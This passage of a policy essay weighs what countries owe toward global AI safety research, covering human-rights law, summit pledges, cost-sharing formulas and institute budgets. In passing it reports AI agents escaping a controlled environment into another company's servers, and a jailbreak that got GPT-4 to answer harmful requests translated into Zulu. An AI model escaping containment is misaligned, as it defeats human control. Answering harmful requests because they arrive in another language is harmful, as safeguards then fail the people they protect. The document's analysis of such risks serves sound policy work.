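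The United States has long rejected this reading. It takes the word "and" literally, so in its view the covenant protects only people who are both on American territory and under American jurisdiction. In 2017 it disputed two duties in the committee's draft on the right to life: the duty to people abroad and the duty to protect people from private companies. European judges have also been cautious about extending states' duties beyond their borders. In 2024 the European Court dismissed a complaint by young Portuguese people about the emissions of 32 other countries, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction.

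This disagreement matters much less for the risk of extinction than for harms that fall mainly on other countries, such as an attack on a hospital in Nairobi. An AI system that killed everyone would kill Americans too, so the precautions that the United States owed its own residents would also protect Kenyans.

### Is the United States breaking the covenant?

The United States ratified the covenant in 1992, so another country could accuse it of failing to protect its own residents' lives. That country could argue that the American government foresaw the danger, since a 2023 White House research plan listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among AI's long-term risks, and that the government has chosen not to make precautions compulsory. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and expressly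 rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Licensing is one of the controls that the European Court expects for dangerous activities.

The European Court has no authority over the United States, and American officials could reply that each country may choose how to protect life. The federal government has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers before release, and it has used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It is debatable whether these measures amount to proper care. The strongest objection is to the federal government's reliance on voluntary access, because a developer that refuses it may be the one most in need of inspection.

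Even a strong case might achieve little. Individuals can't bring complaints against the United States to the Human Rights Committee. Other states can if they have also accepted the procedure for complaints between states, but the committee can only try to settle the dispute and can't impose penalties. The procedure doesn't cover China, which signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also part of customary law, which would bind China too.

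### The no-harm rule

Another rule of customary law, the no-harm rule, deals more clearly with harm across borders. Under it, a state must not let activities on its territory cause serious damage in another. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland in the American state of Washington. A tribunal held Canada responsible, and its 1941 decision became a leading authority for the rule. In 1949 the ICJ also held Albania responsible when mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

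In *‘Handle with Care’*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that both principles apply to AI. They describe due diligence as a standard of conduct, which usually means a state must take proper care but need not guarantee success. For AI, they think proper care may include impact assessments, testing and continued oversight.

States must also act on what they should have known. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, as Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. If an American company's agents got into a Kenyan hospital's servers next year, the US government could hardly claim that the break-in was unforeseeable.

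The no-harm rule is harder to apply to a disaster that hasn't happened. The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury, which nobody can supply before the injury occurs. Later environmental law puts more weight on prevention, and in a 2025 opinion on climate change the ICJ treated precaution as part of due diligence. But states disagree about whether the duty extends to digital harms. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule.

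A June 2026 report by the UN human rights office treats due diligence as an obligation of states as well as a tool for companies, as García Salamanca notes in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office holds that states must regulate private firms throughout the AI supply chain and cooperate on cross-border risks. But the high-risk uses the office singles out, such as policing, welfare and border control, are very different from the training of frontier models.

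### What governments promised

States came closest to promising money or researchers for AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there agreeing that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolving to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

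Ten countries and the European Union added to this with a declaration in Seoul in May 2024. They backed the creation of AI safety institutes and said they would "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". China did not join the declaration.

About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. Countries can therefore refuse to sign because they want less safety work or because they want more.

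The United States, Britain and China endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than eighty other countries and organisations. The declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, and its plan to pool safety tools and benchmarks was voluntary.

In July 2026 all 193 UN members had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity, while most other groups put safety first. A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. Some participants in a later discussion found the Geneva talks too abstract. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and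 its present mandate ends with that meeting.

### Can a non-binding declaration create an obligation?

None of these declarations is legally binding, but most promises aren't, and breaking them can still be wrong. If you promise to drive a friend to hospital and then stay in bed, you have wronged her even though no court would have made you go. States can also bind themselves legally through a public statement, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about France's announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the state must intend to be legally bound, and governments word summit declarations to avoid suggesting that they do.

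The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations the promise created. If I deliberately assure you that I will do something, knowing that you want the assurance, I normally have to do it unless you release me. If I carelessly lead you to expect it, warning you in time or compensating you for your loss may be enough.

The Bletchley signatories meant to reassure one another, but they named no sum, date or project. Kenya, which also signed, could reasonably expect Canada to do something for safety research and to explain itself if it stopped, but had no reason to count on C$150 million. The resulting obligation is real but very small, since a signatory with Canada's means could meet it with a modest grant and would break it only by doing nothing.

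Governments bargain over the wording of non-binding texts like the Bletchley declaration, and two of them refused to sign the one in Paris. That is hard to explain if such texts entitle nobody to expect anything, as diplomats might argue on the grounds that everyone at Bletchley understood what "non-binding" meant.

The United States signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, and his successor has openly changed course. A democracy has to be able to change its policies, and a non-binding text leaves more room for this than a treaty does. The open change of course gave other countries fair warning, which is enough if the declarations only created loose expectations. If they were promises in Scanlon's full sense, the other signatories still have a complaint. For research funding, the vagueness of the texts favours the view that they only created loose expectations.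 Norway did not sign at Bletchley, so any duty it has to contribute can't rest on what others promised there.

### Regulating at home and paying for research abroad

The UN's most senior human rights official has asked for more than the summits delivered. In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) called for independent verification and for "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" to agree on red lines. In an open letter a week later, he wrote that the few states hosting frontier developers have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wants those states to require reports of serious incidents and to verify what AI systems can do. He also urged China and the United States to align their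 approaches so that competition doesn't drive standards down.

A good deal of existing law supports Türk's demand on host states, although his speech doesn't itself create law. Suppliers such as the Netherlands have a weaker legal duty because the dangerous activity takes place elsewhere, but his call supports the moral case for asking their customers about safety. He is asking both groups of governments to set limits and enforce them. The law offers much less support for the separate demand that states pay for research in another country.

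The law does require some cooperation. In 2001 the Law of the Sea tribunal ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant and to work out ways of dealing with them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also requires its parties to cooperate and share information. A country could meet such duties by passing on test results, without funding any researchers.

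In the 1992 climate convention, richer countries agreed to provide money to developing ones. No AI treaty contains a comparable commitment. The closest general rule is in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose parties agree to act through "international assistance and co-operation, especially economic and technical". When states discussed a complaints procedure for that covenant in 2005, several rich ones, including Canada, Britain and France, described such assistance as an important moral obligation but denied that anyone was legally entitled to it. Their acceptance of a moral obligation supports the view that rich countries owe help, but it concerned rights such as health and food, and applying it to AI safety requires a further argument.

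A host state that leaves frontier developers free to ignore basic precautions is therefore probably breaching a legal duty of care, although we can't be sure because the law on uncertain, non-environmental dangers is unsettled. Canada has the same kind of duty over Cohere's work. It must also protect its own residents from foreseeable threats from AI built anywhere, and might do so by securing hospital computers. But no rule of international law required Canada to give C$150 million to LawZero, and none would have set the amount.

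## How large would a fair share be?

No treaty sets the amount a country owes, so anyone who thinks Canada owes a fair share has to calculate one. That requires estimating how much the world should spend on AI safety and choosing a rule for dividing the total among countries. A mistake in either step could make Canada's share too small.

### What the whole effort should cost

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the total using the methods governments use for road safety. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. If the risk is ten to twenty years away, people could reasonably pay 5 to 10% of their income every year to eliminate it. Jones compares this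 with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

Those percentages are the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. Money may remove only part of it, so Jones builds a model. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and at the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The chance that it does is

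δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e<sup>−αx</sup>

Here x is spending on safety, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. The exponential term means that the first dollars do the most good. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point

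s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the fraction of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, about 180 times a year's consumption. With values that Jones considers cautious, a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%.

His main calculation also starts from a risk of 1%. He assumes that money could remove half of it, and that devoting a whole year's GDP to safety would eliminate half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones goes on to change one assumption at a time:

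| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

He also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Counting a single future generation nearly doubles the main result. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments don't need to count future generations to justify spending more, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending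 on preventing catastrophes.

Jones's percentages look too high even by his own value of life. In the main calculation, each American would pay about $134,000 over ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The cause seems to be that the March 2025 version of the paper compares a life worth 180 years of consumption with income measured in ten-year blocks. When both are measured in years, the main case for spending disappears. Spending a whole year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000.

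After that correction, the answer depends heavily on how likely disaster is. If the risk is 5%, which was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, optimal spending is again about 8% of GDP a year.

Using a different method, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. But this figure assumes the risk would be eliminated entirely, which no research programme can guarantee. They also assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year if it caused no catastrophe, so the people in their model have an enormous amount to lose.

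Current spending may be too low even though these estimates are weak. Jones has to guess what trillions of dollars would achieve, and the first few billion would probably do more good per dollar because the field is so small. Suppose the world spent $10 billion a year on AI safety, less than 0.01% of its output. Even if we valued each life at only $1 million, to allow for lower incomes outside America, the money would be well spent if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 800,000. Nobody can prove that it would, but the claim is far more modest than those behind the percentages in the table. The scientists who met in Venice probably wanted more, since they proposed research funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Ten billion dollars is a defensible total to divide, and a larger one may be too.

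### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments have argued for more than thirty years about how to divide the cost of limiting climate change. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The responsibilities are common because every country has a stake in the climate and must at least report its emissions. They are differentiated because rich countries had emitted more and could afford more. Developed countries therefore agreed to take the lead, and the richest of them agreed to pay some of the developing countries' costs.

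The negotiators turned this idea into fixed lists of countries, which became outdated. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only the listed developed countries had to limit their emissions. China had no target, although within about ten years it was emitting more carbon dioxide than any other country. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly for this reason. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments kept the old phrase, added "in the light of different national circumstances", and let each country set its own target.

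Some writers now want to apply the principle to AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes differentiated responsibilities on the climate convention's model, within a system centred on the United Nations. It objects that developing countries bear the burdens of AI with little influence over it. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and most of the writing group came from Chinese institutes, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led the project.

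The proposal could be convenient for China. The climate convention treats China as a developing country, so copying its lists unchanged would make the United States pay for frontier AI and exempt China, the other main host. Alibaba and Tencent, which both build large models, contributed to the project. This is a good reason to reject the lists, but the case for differentiating between countries remains, because they differ in what they can afford and in how much of the danger comes from their own companies.

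### A formula for four countries

Climate researchers have found a way to do without lists. In the Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which the Stockholm Environment Institute and the research group EcoEquity developed in the 2000s, a country's share of the effort is a weighted sum of its capacity and its responsibility. Capacity is income above a threshold of $7,500 a person per year, so that nobody has to pay out of money they need to escape poverty. Responsibility is past emissions. The same formula would work for AI:

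share = a × (portion of capacity) + (1 − a) × (portion of responsibility)

The weight a can be any value from 0 to 1. Calculating a fair share for AI also requires a substitute for emissions. A crude one is the number of notable models a country's organisations produced in 2025, which was 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

Suppose Canada and India agreed to fund the whole $10 billion programme themselves. Both score zero for responsibility here because neither has a frontier developer.

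| | United States | China | Canada | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $90,000 | $14,000 | $55,000 | $3,000 |
| National income above the threshold | $28.4 trillion | $9.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $0 |
| Portion of capacity | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0% |
| Portion of responsibility | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| **Share, with two equal weights** | **67%** | **30%** | **3%** | **0%** |
| Portion of talent | 53% | 30% | 7% | 10% |
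| **Share, with three equal weights** | **63%** | **30%** | **4%** | **3%** |

The weights are moral choices, so no fact about AI can determine what a should be. If a is 1, only the ability-to-pay principle counts, and Canada owes about $500 million a year. If a is 0, only the contribution principle counts, and Canada owes nothing. With equal weights, Canada owes about $250 million a year, but choosing equal weights is also a moral position that needs a defence.

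One defence is based on what the money pays for. A host country has a duty to pay for basic precautions against its own companies' models, just as a farmer has a duty to pay for his bull's fence, and it can't ask its neighbours to share that cost. Research into dangers that would remain after hosts took those precautions is closer to aid, so ability to pay is a fairer basis for dividing its cost. On this view, 1 − a is the fraction of the programme spent on precautions the hosts should have taken anyway, and equal weights are right if that fraction is about half.

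The choice of exchange rate can matter as much as the weights. The table converts incomes at market rates. Adjusting them for lower prices in China and India would raise China's portion of capacity from 23% to about 45%, slightly above the American portion, and would give India 10%. Market rates seem fairer here because a government that rents chips and competes for researchers pays close to world prices, although adjusted incomes better measure how well people live.

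The table also applies the threshold to each country's average income. The climate framework applies it to individual incomes instead, so a wealthy family in Mumbai adds to India's capacity even if most Indians are poor. This method would give India a small share even at market exchange rates.

### Should talent raise the bill?

The talent row in the table is based on each country's AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024. Adding talent as a third, equally weighted term raises Canada's share by about half. India would owe roughly $350 million a year instead of nothing, even though its average income is far below the threshold.

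This is a poor result, and better data wouldn't fix it. Each safety paper by Indian researchers would slightly raise India's bill, so the formula would penalise the work it is meant to encourage. Expertise is a better guide to who should do the research than to who should pay for it. A doctor at a car crash must do more than other bystanders but needn't pay more towards the ambulance. If India's researchers are well placed to run part of the programme, the other three countries should cover the cost. Canada could contribute some of its $250 million as researchers' time.

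Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. This would avoid arguments about national shares, since whoever bought the most chips would pay the most. Nvidia, the leading supplier, sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, so a 1% tax on them would have raised more than $1 billion. But the tax would add as much to the price of a chip for weather forecasting as to one for training a dangerous model. The government that collected the tax would also decide what to fund with it, unless it agreed to give the revenue to an international body.

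### What governments actually pay

The budgets of AI safety institutes are the easiest government spending to compare. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years. Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years (AAP, *AI on a budget*).

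The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, NIST. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, puts the centre's latest allocation at $10 million. Singapore's government put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's safety institute in 2024. The figure for Singapore below assumes the money lasts five years.

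| Country | Institute's budget per year | In US dollars | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million | $80 million | $20 |
| Singapore | S$10 million | $8 million | $13 |
| Canada | C$10 million | $7 million | $3 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | $5 million | $3 |
| United States | $10 million | $10 million | $0.30 |

Britain's figure, 0.002% of GDP, is the highest in the last column. Together, the five institutes cost about $110 million a year. If their governments divided that sum by capacity alone, the United States would pay 79% of it instead of the current 9%, and Britain would pay 10% instead of 73%. Canada and Australia pay close to their shares, but only because the total is so small. Canada's $250 million share of the $10 billion programme would be about 35 times what it gives its institute.

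Several of these budgets may soon rise. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute an additional £120 million (about $161 million, as converted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If that money covers four years, it will raise the institute's yearly budget by half. The American centre's budget would grow from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 under the plan in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*, but it would still be less than a dollar per million dollars of GDP.

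The Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) calls for A$100 million a year for the country's AI Safety Institute in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. That is small beside a federal budget of A$735 billion, but it would put Australia's funding well ahead of Britain's relative to GDP. Chaney makes a business case for the increase. She points out that the British institute, which has sixteen times the Australian one's funding, gets early access to major models for testing, and she thinks a stronger Australian institute would attract researchers and help shape international standards. Her argument doesn't depend on Australia owing anything to people abroad, although they would benefit too.

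### What the budgets leave out

An institute's budget can be a small part of what a government spends on AI safety. It leaves out university grants and testing by intelligence agencies and national laboratories. NIST alone has $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the American centre receives less than a fifth. In Canada, the C$150 million for LawZero would come to C$30 million a year if it lasted five years, three times the institute's budget.

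Contributions in kind can be larger than cash. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and HM Treasury expects OpenAI and Anthropic to support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their list price, but they could still be very valuable to the laboratory. Britain also contributes access to public computing facilities, which the institute's budget may not show.

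Adding up every announcement would produce a different error by counting some money twice. Canada gave C$1 million for alignment research to a British-led project that BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes as a $29 million initiative. Adding Canada's contribution to the project's total would count the same C$1 million again.

Some of the institutes' work also falls outside AI safety in the narrow sense. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) gives the Australian institute the job of helping to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, including standards of fairness and transparency. That may be well worth doing, but it does little to protect people in other countries from a dangerous model.

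Low public spending doesn't prove that a host country is neglecting its duty, either. If American law required developers to test their models thoroughly, the companies would pay, and the United States could meet much of its share at almost no cost to taxpayers. It has no such federal requirement, however, so this doesn't excuse its $10 million.

There is no official figure for total spending on AI safety. If governments, charities and companies together spent ten times as much as the five institutes, the total would be $1.1 billion a year, about 0.001% of world output. By comparison, private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and investment has grown since. Growiec and Prettner also describe safety spending as tiny, even compared with what the AI industry spends on research.

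The size of private investment makes it hard to argue that the countries hosting the AI industry can't afford more safety work. It doesn't measure how much of that work the world needs, since an industry can double its sales without becoming twice as dangerous. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Charles Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". That conclusion is much more reliable than his estimates of the right number.

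Governments tend to spend more on spreading AI than on making it safe. The Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* lists C$100 million to help small and medium-sized businesses build and adopt AI, twice the institute's initial funding.

### Are poorer countries exempt?

A threshold of $7,500 a person exempts Kenya and most other poor countries from paying. That seems right, because their governments would have to take the money from people who lack decent schools and clinics. Taking that money would be especially hard to defend when the danger comes mainly from companies in much richer countries.

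Poor countries that are exempt from paying still have other duties. If a poor country attracted a frontier developer by promising never to inspect its models, people abroad would be in as much danger as if a rich country had made the same promise, and the duty not to harm them applies to countries at every income level. The government would have to refuse the project, or accept it only if somebody else paid for proper supervision. Poor countries can also do some things cheaply, such as reporting AI incidents to other governments, much as they already report their emissions.

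China can't claim the exemption. Its average income is nearly twice the threshold, and its developers build some of the world's most capable models. With equal weights, its share in the table is twelve times Canada's, even though Canada's average income is about four times China's. This is to be expected if a country's share depends on the danger it hosts as well as its wealth.

### Are they owed help?

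Poor countries can ask for help as compensation or as aid. A host country that let its AI companies skip obvious precautions owes the victims compensation, while help from Canada would be aid, so the host country should pay first.

Climate finance suggests that promises of help need dates and amounts. In 2009, developed countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year by 2020. They reached that figure two years late, in 2022, and critics complained that much of the money was loans. Even so, because the promise had an amount and a date, everyone could see how far short the donors had fallen. For AI, the World Internet Conference cites a UN resolution on building countries' capacity and a report by the secretary-general on "innovative voluntary financing options", but under a voluntary scheme a country can give nothing without breaking a promise.

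A modest commitment could make a large difference. If a tenth of the $10 billion programme went to the roughly 75 countries that the World Bank classes as low- or lower-middle-income, each would receive about $13 million a year on average, nearly twice what Canada's institute gets. They could use it to train regulators and protect hospital computers. But this would leave less money for other work, such as research on keeping control of AI systems, which also protects people in poorer countries. A government that wanted to do the most for those people might therefore spend some of the money on research at home.

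### Who gets to define safety?

A country can have a claim to a voice even if it pays nothing. People who live next to a chemical plant may question its safety rules without owning shares in it, because they will breathe the fumes. The UN General Assembly accepted something similar for AI in 2024, when it committed to "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" (quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The same paper records a complaint from civil society organisations that the UN's approach could do more for meaningful participation.

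Poorer countries have reason to worry that whoever pays for safety work will define it. NIST describes the planned expansion of the American centre as a way to promote the "global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors. Ayres and Charlton want their institute to ensure that AI "aligns with Australia’s values". Poorer countries could make the same complaint about defining AI safety as the prevention of severe harm, because that definition leaves out unfair credit scoring and badly paid data labelling. These problems may matter more to many Kenyans today than a loss of control that may never happen.

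Rich governments can rightly say that their work on preventing AI from causing human extinction protects people in poorer countries too. That argument is much weaker for smaller disasters, where somebody has to choose which dangers to prepare for and whose hospitals to protect. For example, safety testers have to choose which languages to test in. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to answer most of the harmful requests they tried by translating them into languages such as Zulu. The model had refused nearly all the same requests in English, so testers who worked only in English would have missed the problem.

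Donors may object that they will give less if they can't control how others spend the money. The fund that helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer has managed this conflict since the early 1990s. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. When they can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can decide how to spend the money without support from the other.

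An AI safety fund could copy this arrangement for the work that countries pay for together. The arrangement would work less well for testing unreleased models, because neither the developers nor their governments are likely to give fourteen countries access to dangerous capabilities. Poorer countries could still help decide which harms the testers look for, and in which languages.

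## When does limited capacity excuse a country?

A government can accept that its country owes a share of the world's AI safety work and still ask to be excused. Officials in Finland might say that the country can't afford it. They might say that Finland has no frontier models to test, too little computing power and too few people with the right skills. Or they might say that nothing Finland does will change what American and Chinese companies build. A country can have a good case for one of these excuses and a poor case for the others. Norway, for instance, has plenty of money but no frontier models.

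### Ought implies can

A country that says it lacks the means to contribute is relying on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. If you can't swim and have no rope, you do nothing wrong by staying on the bank while a stranger drowns. Similarly, Finland can't have a duty to test a model whose developer refuses to share it.

Limited capacity excuses less than officials might hope. A country that could pay for a laboratory by raising taxes is able to pay for it, even if it has good reasons not to. A minister whose parliament votes down a grant may have done everything she could, but parliament is part of the state, so the state has chosen not to pay, which is different from being unable to.

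Inability is also a poor excuse for those who brought it on themselves. In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong described a man, Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six o'clock but at five goes to see a film at a cinema more than an hour from the meeting place. Adams can no longer keep his promise, yet it still seems true that he ought to meet Brown at six. Sinnott-Armstrong took this as a counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Its defenders can answer that Adams had a duty to stay away from the cinema, and that he broke it at five. He is to blame on either view. Likewise, a government that closes its testing institute to save money can't use a shortage of testers as an excuse two years later when a dangerous model appears.

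Limited capacity also doesn't excuse a country for doing nothing. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers isn't at fault for losing the other, but he would be if he stayed in his chair because he couldn't save both. Canada can't make AI safe on its own, but it can pay for research and test the models it has access to.

### Money and its rival uses

Every rich country can afford to contribute something to global AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded body of its kind, costs about 0.002% of British GDP. Governments can also find much larger sums when they take a danger seriously. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest British Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that money will protect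 Britain rather than other countries, but spending on this scale makes it hard to believe that a rich country has nothing to spare.

A better version of the plea is that the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in global health. If malaria programmes could save a life for every $5,000, the British institute's yearly budget of about $80 million would save 16,000 people. To do as much good for people alive today by preventing extinction, the institute would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 500,000 every year. Whether that is plausible depends on how large the risk is. If it is 5%, the institute has to remove only 1/25,000 of it. If it is 0.01%, the institute has to remove 1/50 of it, which is a lot to expect of one institute. The comparison leaves out smaller disasters that the institute might prevent, such as attacks on hospitals.

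A government can't use this argument unless it spends the money on health. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence. The cut was about £6 billion a year, a hundred times the institute's budget, so closing the institute would have saved very little of the aid. Norway, which gives about 1% of its national income in aid, could make the argument more honestly.

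Skilled people could be put to work on other causes too, though they are harder to move between causes than money. A researcher who studies how AI agents deceive their users has no special talent for distributing mosquito nets, but she might be able to use AI to design a malaria drug. Countries could reasonably specialise, so that those with many AI researchers do more for AI safety and others do more for health, as long as each does a fair amount overall. Finland would then have an excuse for not running a large safety laboratory if it were doing more than its share against malaria.

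### Working without frontier models

Most countries can't access the newest models. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. It gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. The British institute got access and the European Union received an offer after talks, but most governments got neither access nor an offer, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

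Even Britain can lose access to new models, because its AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The institute went 17 days without access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Britain had no duty to test Mythos 5.1 during those days because it couldn't, but it could still press Washington to drop the request.

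A country without access to the newest closed models can study open-weight ones, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that these two models were roughly as skilled at cyberattacks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models also need their own safety research, because users can remove their safeguards. Finland could do that research without anyone's permission, on rented chips if necessary.

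Finland wouldn't have to build its own testing software either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, a free testing program from the British institute. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Some useful work, such as recording AI incidents or studying how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement, doesn't require an advanced model.

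A country too small to run its own institute can share one with others. Chatham House considers whether middle powers should instead align with the United States or China to win access, but warns that this doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Britain's 17 days support the warning, since few countries are closer to the United States. In April, Britain's technology secretary had said that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A joint institute would have more staff than any of the four could hire alone, and a developer might find it harder to refuse four customers than one.

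A lack of means can excuse a country from a particular task, such as testing an unreleased model, but it is very unlikely to excuse a rich country from every task.

### Three ways contributions combine

A country that says it can't change the outcome is claiming, in effect, that its safety work would be as useless as half a bridge. If so, it should spend its money on something else, but whether this is true depends on how its work combines with everyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities in 1983, and Blomquist and colleagues apply them to AI. Contributions may add up, protection may depend on the weakest link, or it may depend on the single best effort.

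Suppose three countries, called Large, Medium and Small, spend $100 million, $40 million and $10 million on some kind of safety work. If contributions add up, everyone's protection depends on the total. If the weakest link matters, it depends on the lowest of the three amounts. If the best effort matters, it depends on the highest. The table shows the amount that counts in each case, in millions of dollars.

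| | Adding up | Weakest link | Single best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 10 | 100 |
| Small spends $10 million more at home | 160 | 20 | 100 |
| Small gives Large an extra $10 million | 160 | 10 | 110 |
| Large gives Small $10 million from its own budget | 150 | 20 | 90 |

Different countries' efforts to find flaws in models mostly add up, because their testers try different attacks in different languages. A tester in Helsinki who gets round a model's safeguards contributes something no matter how many testers there are in California. Incident reports add up in the same way. Small's extra $10 million is worth as much here as anyone else's, at least until testers start finding the same flaws.

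Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a round island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is similar, because someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs only one supplier that doesn't check its customers. Blomquist and colleagues think basic monitoring of AI also works like this. In such cases, a small country can matter as much as a large one. In the table, Small doubles everyone's protection by spending another $10 million at home, and Large can achieve the same result by covering that cost.

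Some kinds of work are hard to classify. Blomquist and colleagues treat shared safety standards as work in which countries' contributions add up, and compare them to the rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they warn that developers may move to countries with less burdensome rules. Where that is a real possibility, a standard is more like a sea wall, because one lax country can undermine it for the others.

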